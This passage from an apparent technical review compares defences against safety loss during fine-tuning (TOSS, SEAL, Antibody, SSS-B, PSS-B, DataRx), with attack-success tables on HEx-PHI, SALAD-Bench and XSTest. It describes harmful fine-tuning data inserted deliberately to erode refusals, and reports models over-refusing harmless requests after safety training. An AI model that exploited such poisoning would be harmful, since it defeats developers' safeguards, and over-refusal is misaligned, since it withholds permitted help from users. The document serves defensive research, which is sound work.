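The first sample's average score is 0.4. Suppose a second sample has four tokens that each score 0.3. A filter that must drop one of the two samples drops the first, including its three useful tokens, while keeping both samples would retain "Sure", the token most likely to encourage compliance. TOSS can remove "Sure" and keep the other tokens.

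The motivation comes from measurements of how fine-tuning changes predictions at each token position. Li and colleagues found that the model's predictions shifted away from those of the safe original and towards those of the harm-trained copy most strongly in the first few tokens, but also at some later positions. Masking the first five tokens of every response improved safety but hurt task performance. In multiple-choice tasks, for example, those tokens may contain the answer.

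Ranking tokens across the whole dataset also matters, because harmful samples contain more tokens to remove than benign ones. A version that removed the same share of tokens from every sample was much less safe. Scores based only on the harm-trained reference model improved safety but reduced task performance, while scores based only on the task-trained reference model did the reverse.

### How much of the gain comes from tokens

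Li and colleagues ran their own comparison with SEAL on RedOrca, again measuring win rates against standard fine-tuning. The TOSS-Pro version retrains the harmful reference model on samples containing the highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | Llama-3, HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca | Llama-2, HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens removed | 52.5 | 65.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
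| DSIR | 67.4 | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 52.0 |
| SEAL | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| TOSS | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 83.2 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9 | 93.8 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 60.7 |

The gaps between TOSS and SEAL on Llama-3 are large, at 30.6 points on HH and 18.7 on HEx-PHI. SEAL's safety scores are close to those in its original paper, so the baseline does not look badly implemented. But removing random tokens, which should have had little effect on safety, also produced a HEx-PHI win rate of 65.0 percent on Llama-3, so moderate differences on that test are hard to interpret.

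The setting also disadvantages SEAL. The paper fixes the discarded share at 10 percent for all methods, but about 20 percent of RedOrca's samples are potentially unsafe, so even a perfect sample-level filter would leave about half of them in place. TOSS removes 10 percent of tokens, which could cover more of the unsafe material if the unsafe responses are short or contain only a few harmful tokens. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because Li and colleagues report that TOSS stayed ahead of SEAL when they varied the discarded share.

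The same concern applies to the most direct test of token-level scoring, in which Li and colleagues averaged the TOSS scores within each sample and removed the highest-scoring samples. This was much less effective than removing tokens. If the sample-level method also discarded 10 percent, it did worse partly because that limited how many harmful samples it could remove. A fairer test would let both methods remove the same share of the harmful text.

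TOSS also did better than SEAL when harmful samples made up a larger share of the data:

| Harmful share | SEAL, HEx-PHI | TOSS, HEx-PHI | SEAL, SlimOrca | TOSS, SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63.4 | 69.7 | 54.1 | 65.8 |
| 50% | 65.2 | 69.4 | 52.5 | 65.7 |
| 70% | 59.9 | 69.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

TOSS's models could become less safe as the harmful share rises, even though their win rate stays nearly constant. The win rate compares them with a model trained on the same mixture without filtering, and that model probably becomes less safe too.

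Another experiment shows how far win rates can differ from ASR. Li and colleagues left privacy violations out of the harmful reference data, then added harmful privacy examples to the fine-tuning set. On HEx-PHI, TOSS won 90.8 percent of comparisons, but its ASR was 53.0 percent, down from 87.6 percent after standard fine-tuning. Li and colleagues measured ASR by searching for refusal phrases, which may overstate how often the models complied. Some TOSS models refused as if speaking to a child, with openings such as "Oh no, little one!", and a keyword search could easily count these refusals as compliance.

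On mostly benign data, token-level scoring was only slightly safer than sample-level scoring. Li and colleagues combined SlimOrca with samples that earlier studies had found to weaken safety, including some identified by He and colleagues. Token-level TOSS and sample-level SEAL had almost the same win rate on HEx-PHI, 55.8 and 55.6 percent. TOSS did better on HH, at 57.6 against 51.8 percent, and on the task, at 60.6 against 52.4. These results fit the claim that token-level scoring preserves useful data, but give less support to the claim that it finds hidden risks in benign samples.

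TOSS depends on how well its harmful reference model is trained. When that model was trained on 1,300 harmful samples, TOSS's HEx-PHI win rate on Llama-2 was about 70 percent. With 1,000 samples it fell to 56.0 percent, and with 500 to 43.8 percent, worse than standard fine-tuning. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised all three win rates to about 74 percent. The method could recover because the fine-tuning set contained many openly harmful samples. It may not recover as well when harmful material is rare or hard to recognise.

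### Antibody's weights within a batch

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps every sample but reduces the influence of those that appear harmful. The setting is a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, which may include harmful samples by accident or on purpose. The method prepares the model before the customer's data arrive, then weights each training batch.

The preparation stage trains the model on refusals while trying to make its loss on harmful answers flat. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the average loss on a set of harmful answers, its sharpness is

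$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert \phi - \theta \rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

Sharpness here is the most that the harmful loss can fall if the parameters move by no more than $\rho$. For a small $\rho$, it is approximately $\rho$ times the gradient norm of the harmful loss. Lowering sharpness therefore makes the gradients from harmful samples smaller at the start of fine-tuning. At the same time, training on refusals keeps harmful answers improbable.

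To combine these aims, Nguyen and colleagues start with the gradient of the refusal loss and add just enough of the sharpness gradient to guarantee progress on both. If a refusal step already lowers sharpness by the required amount, they add nothing. An earlier method, Booster, uses a similar update but adds a constant amount.

In the second stage, Antibody uses what the prepared model has learned about safety to score how harmful each sample appears, and gives suspected harmful samples less weight than the benign samples in the same batch. LinUpper also weights samples within a batch, but it gives more weight to those with high losses. A harmful answer is likely to have a high loss on a safety-trained model, so LinUpper would tend to increase the influence of samples that Antibody is designed to suppress.

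The share of harmful samples in a batch affects how much protection relative weighting provides. Suppose the weights in a batch add up to a fixed total and each harmful sample gets a tenth of the weight of a benign one. If 20 percent of the batch is harmful, harmful samples receive 2.4 percent of the total weight. At 50 percent they receive 9.1 percent, and at 70 percent they receive 18.9 percent. If the whole batch is harmful, they receive all of the weight, so relative weighting provides no protection.

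The number of harmful samples matters as well as their share. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models on GSM8K with harmful samples fixed at 20 percent of the data. Larger datasets improved mathematical accuracy but made the models more harmful. More data also means more training steps, and each step can undo some of the preparation, so harmful gradients that start small may not stay small.

Antibody also divides samples into harmful and benign, with no separate category for harmless-looking samples that weaken refusal. Its preparation stage flattens the loss on harmful answers, which may not shrink the gradients of lists, arithmetic or short replies. Weighting samples by apparent harmfulness could leave these at full weight.

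### Choosing refusals by behaviour and topic

A developer who adds safety examples does not have to find every damaging sample, but still has to choose which examples to add. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, sort them by behaviour into refusals of harmful requests, safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. They added 50 examples of each type in separate runs and found that refusals of harmful requests gave the strongest safety signal.

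Their two main selection methods also both cover a range of harm topics. SSS-B randomly draws the same number of refusals from each topic. PSS-B averages the text embeddings within each topic and selects the refusals closest to that average. Neither method uses the model's loss, gradients or current behaviour.

Pham and colleagues added the selected examples to 20,000 Alpaca samples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the combined data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful requests that includes versions strengthened by attacks.

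| Added examples | Share of Alpaca data | Random | SSS-B | PSS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% | 46.3% |
| 150 | 0.75% | 27.4% | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| 250 | 1.25% | 14.4% | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

SSS-B had a lower ASR than random selection at every size, but the number of examples mattered more. Adding 250 random examples gave a much lower ASR than adding 150 chosen by SSS-B. Careful selection is therefore most useful when safety examples are scarce or when adding more would cause other problems.

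Pham and colleagues report that too many safety examples made models over-refuse, or reject harmless requests. They tested this with XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. A small set of effective examples could limit over-refusal, but refusals of harmful requests also train the model to refuse, so a lower attack success rate (ASR) alone does not show that the selection is better.

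According to the paper's summary, harmfulness fell by up to 41 percent with 0.05 percent additional data. That would be 10 examples, fewer than the smallest set in the results. The 41 percent figure matches the result of a related similarity-based method with 100 examples, or 0.5 percent, which lowered the harm score from 2.37 to 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 4. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from preserving existing refusal training. If the model was the base version of Llama 2 and not the chat version, it had little such training, and the examples taught it to refuse.

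### DataRx and the missing refusal signal

*DataRx* also considers the model's current behaviour when selecting samples. In a preliminary experiment, the paper divided harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely. It paired every request with the same refusal sentence and fine-tuned the model on each group separately. Fine-tuning on the requests the model had answered unsafely gave a lower ASR on all three models tested.

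This bears on whether a filter can safely discard refusals that a model already gives. With equal numbers of examples, refusals that correct a mistake seem more useful than refusals that repeat existing behaviour. The experiment does not show that the second kind is useless, since it might prevent some drift during a long training run.

To turn this into a finer score, DataRx uses the model's hidden states. It averages the final-token states of 100 harmful requests with refusals to get a refusal centre $C_r^l$ at each layer $l$, and does the same for 100 harmful requests with compliant answers to get $C_c^l$. For a request and response $d$, the refusal score is

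$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l(d), C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d), C_c^l\big)\Big]$$

where $h^l(d)$ is the final-token state and $L$ is the number of layers. DataRx then asks the model to answer the same request and subtracts the refusal score of its answer from that of the refusal in the dataset. It selects the examples with the largest differences.

For a request about how to deface Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scores 0.140 and the model's own answer scores −0.100, a difference of 0.240. For a request about robbing the Louvre, the scores are 0.148 and 0.172, a difference of −0.024. This example ranks low because the model's own answer is already a stronger refusal than the dataset's.

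The main experiments added one safety example for every 100 task samples, or about 70 to 100 examples per run. The safety examples came from the BeaverTails and Aegis datasets. The table gives the ASR averaged over three safety tests and seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation.

| Added data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
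| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, SSS-B | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, PSS-B | 31.1% | 27.7% | 69.4% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, SSS-B | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, PSS-B | 6.8% | 7.7% | 32.7% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

The paper emphasises the fall from 59.2 to 13.7 percent on Llama-3, but adding random BeaverTails examples was worse than adding none. DataRx selects only from refusals of harmful requests, while random selection can pick unsafe answers. SSS-B and PSS-B also use only refusals, so they are better comparisons. With BeaverTails, DataRx's ASR was still roughly half of SSS-B's on Llama-3 and Qwen, but with Aegis it was only 1 to 3 points lower. Switching from BeaverTails to Aegis lowered ASR more than changing the selection method within Aegis did.

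An ablation compared ranking examples by the refusal score of the dataset's response alone with ranking them after subtracting the score of the model's own answer. The subtraction lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) in all six combinations of model and safety dataset. With Aegis on Llama-3, ASR fell from 3.4 to 0.7 percent. With BeaverTails on Mistral, it fell only from 45.4 to 40.2 percent, which suggests that selection cannot fully compensate for weak initial safety or poor examples.

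Some of the paper's reported results are inconsistent. For Llama-3, a later table gives DataRx an ASR of 17.2 percent with BeaverTails and 5.5 percent with Aegis, compared with the 13.7 and 4.3 percent reported earlier. For both Llama-3 and Qwen, six of the seven task accuracies are identical to two decimal places across the two safety datasets. Models trained on different examples would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the claim that DataRx preserves task performance needs checking.

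In experiments that varied the amount of safety data during fine-tuning on GSM8K, lower ASR again generally came with more refusals of harmless XSTest requests. More safety data did not always lower ASR, even with Aegis. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that TOSS refused harmless requests about as often as the methods they compared it with.

DataRx has no loss-based or gradient-based baseline, so it is unclear whether hidden states are necessary. If every example uses the same refusal sentence, that sentence will probably have a low loss on requests the model already refuses and a high loss on requests it would comply with. Ranking refusals by loss might therefore produce a similar order without generating any answers. Neither SEAL nor TOSS was tested against the two-anchor score of He and colleagues or the SafeTulu filter.

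### Extra models, data and passes

The methods require different resources beyond ordinary fine-tuning:

| Method | Extra training | Extra data | Extra scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | A selector and one or two model copies | A large safe dataset | Included in selector training |
| TOSS | Two LoRA reference models | Harmful answers and good task examples | Two forward passes over the fine-tuning data |
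| Antibody | A preparation stage | Refusals and harmful answers | Weights for every batch |
| SSS-B and PSS-B | None | A pool of safety examples | Behaviour and topic labels, plus embeddings for PSS-B |
| DataRx | None | A pool of safety examples and 200 anchors | A generated answer and two forward passes per candidate |

In Shen and colleagues' tests on Merlinite, standard fine-tuning took 16 hours. Training SEAL's selector took 14 hours with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 20 hours with a 3.8-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on 80 percent of the data then took another 13 hours. A developer can reuse the selected data for other models, which spreads the selector's training time across them. TOSS also allows reuse, but only between models with the same tokenizer, since its masks apply to individual tokens. Data selected with Llama-3-8B gave HEx-PHI win rates of 69.9 percent on a 1-billion-parameter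 Llama model and 66.9 percent on a 3-billion-parameter one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that TOSS takes more compute than repairing a model after fine-tuning. In their test on RedOrca, TOSS had a HEx-PHI win rate of 87.5 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for SafetyLock and 44.0 percent for Circuit Breakers, two such repair methods. RedOrca contained thousands of openly harmful samples, which makes repair especially difficult.

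DataRx and the behaviour-based methods usually have less to score, because they examine a pool of safety examples rather than the whole fine-tuning set. Pham and colleagues used a pool of only 2,483 examples. However, DataRx must generate new answers for each model it protects, while SSS-B and PSS-B can reuse their labels. None of these three methods removes harmful samples from the customer's data, so a developer who suspects there are some would still need a filter.
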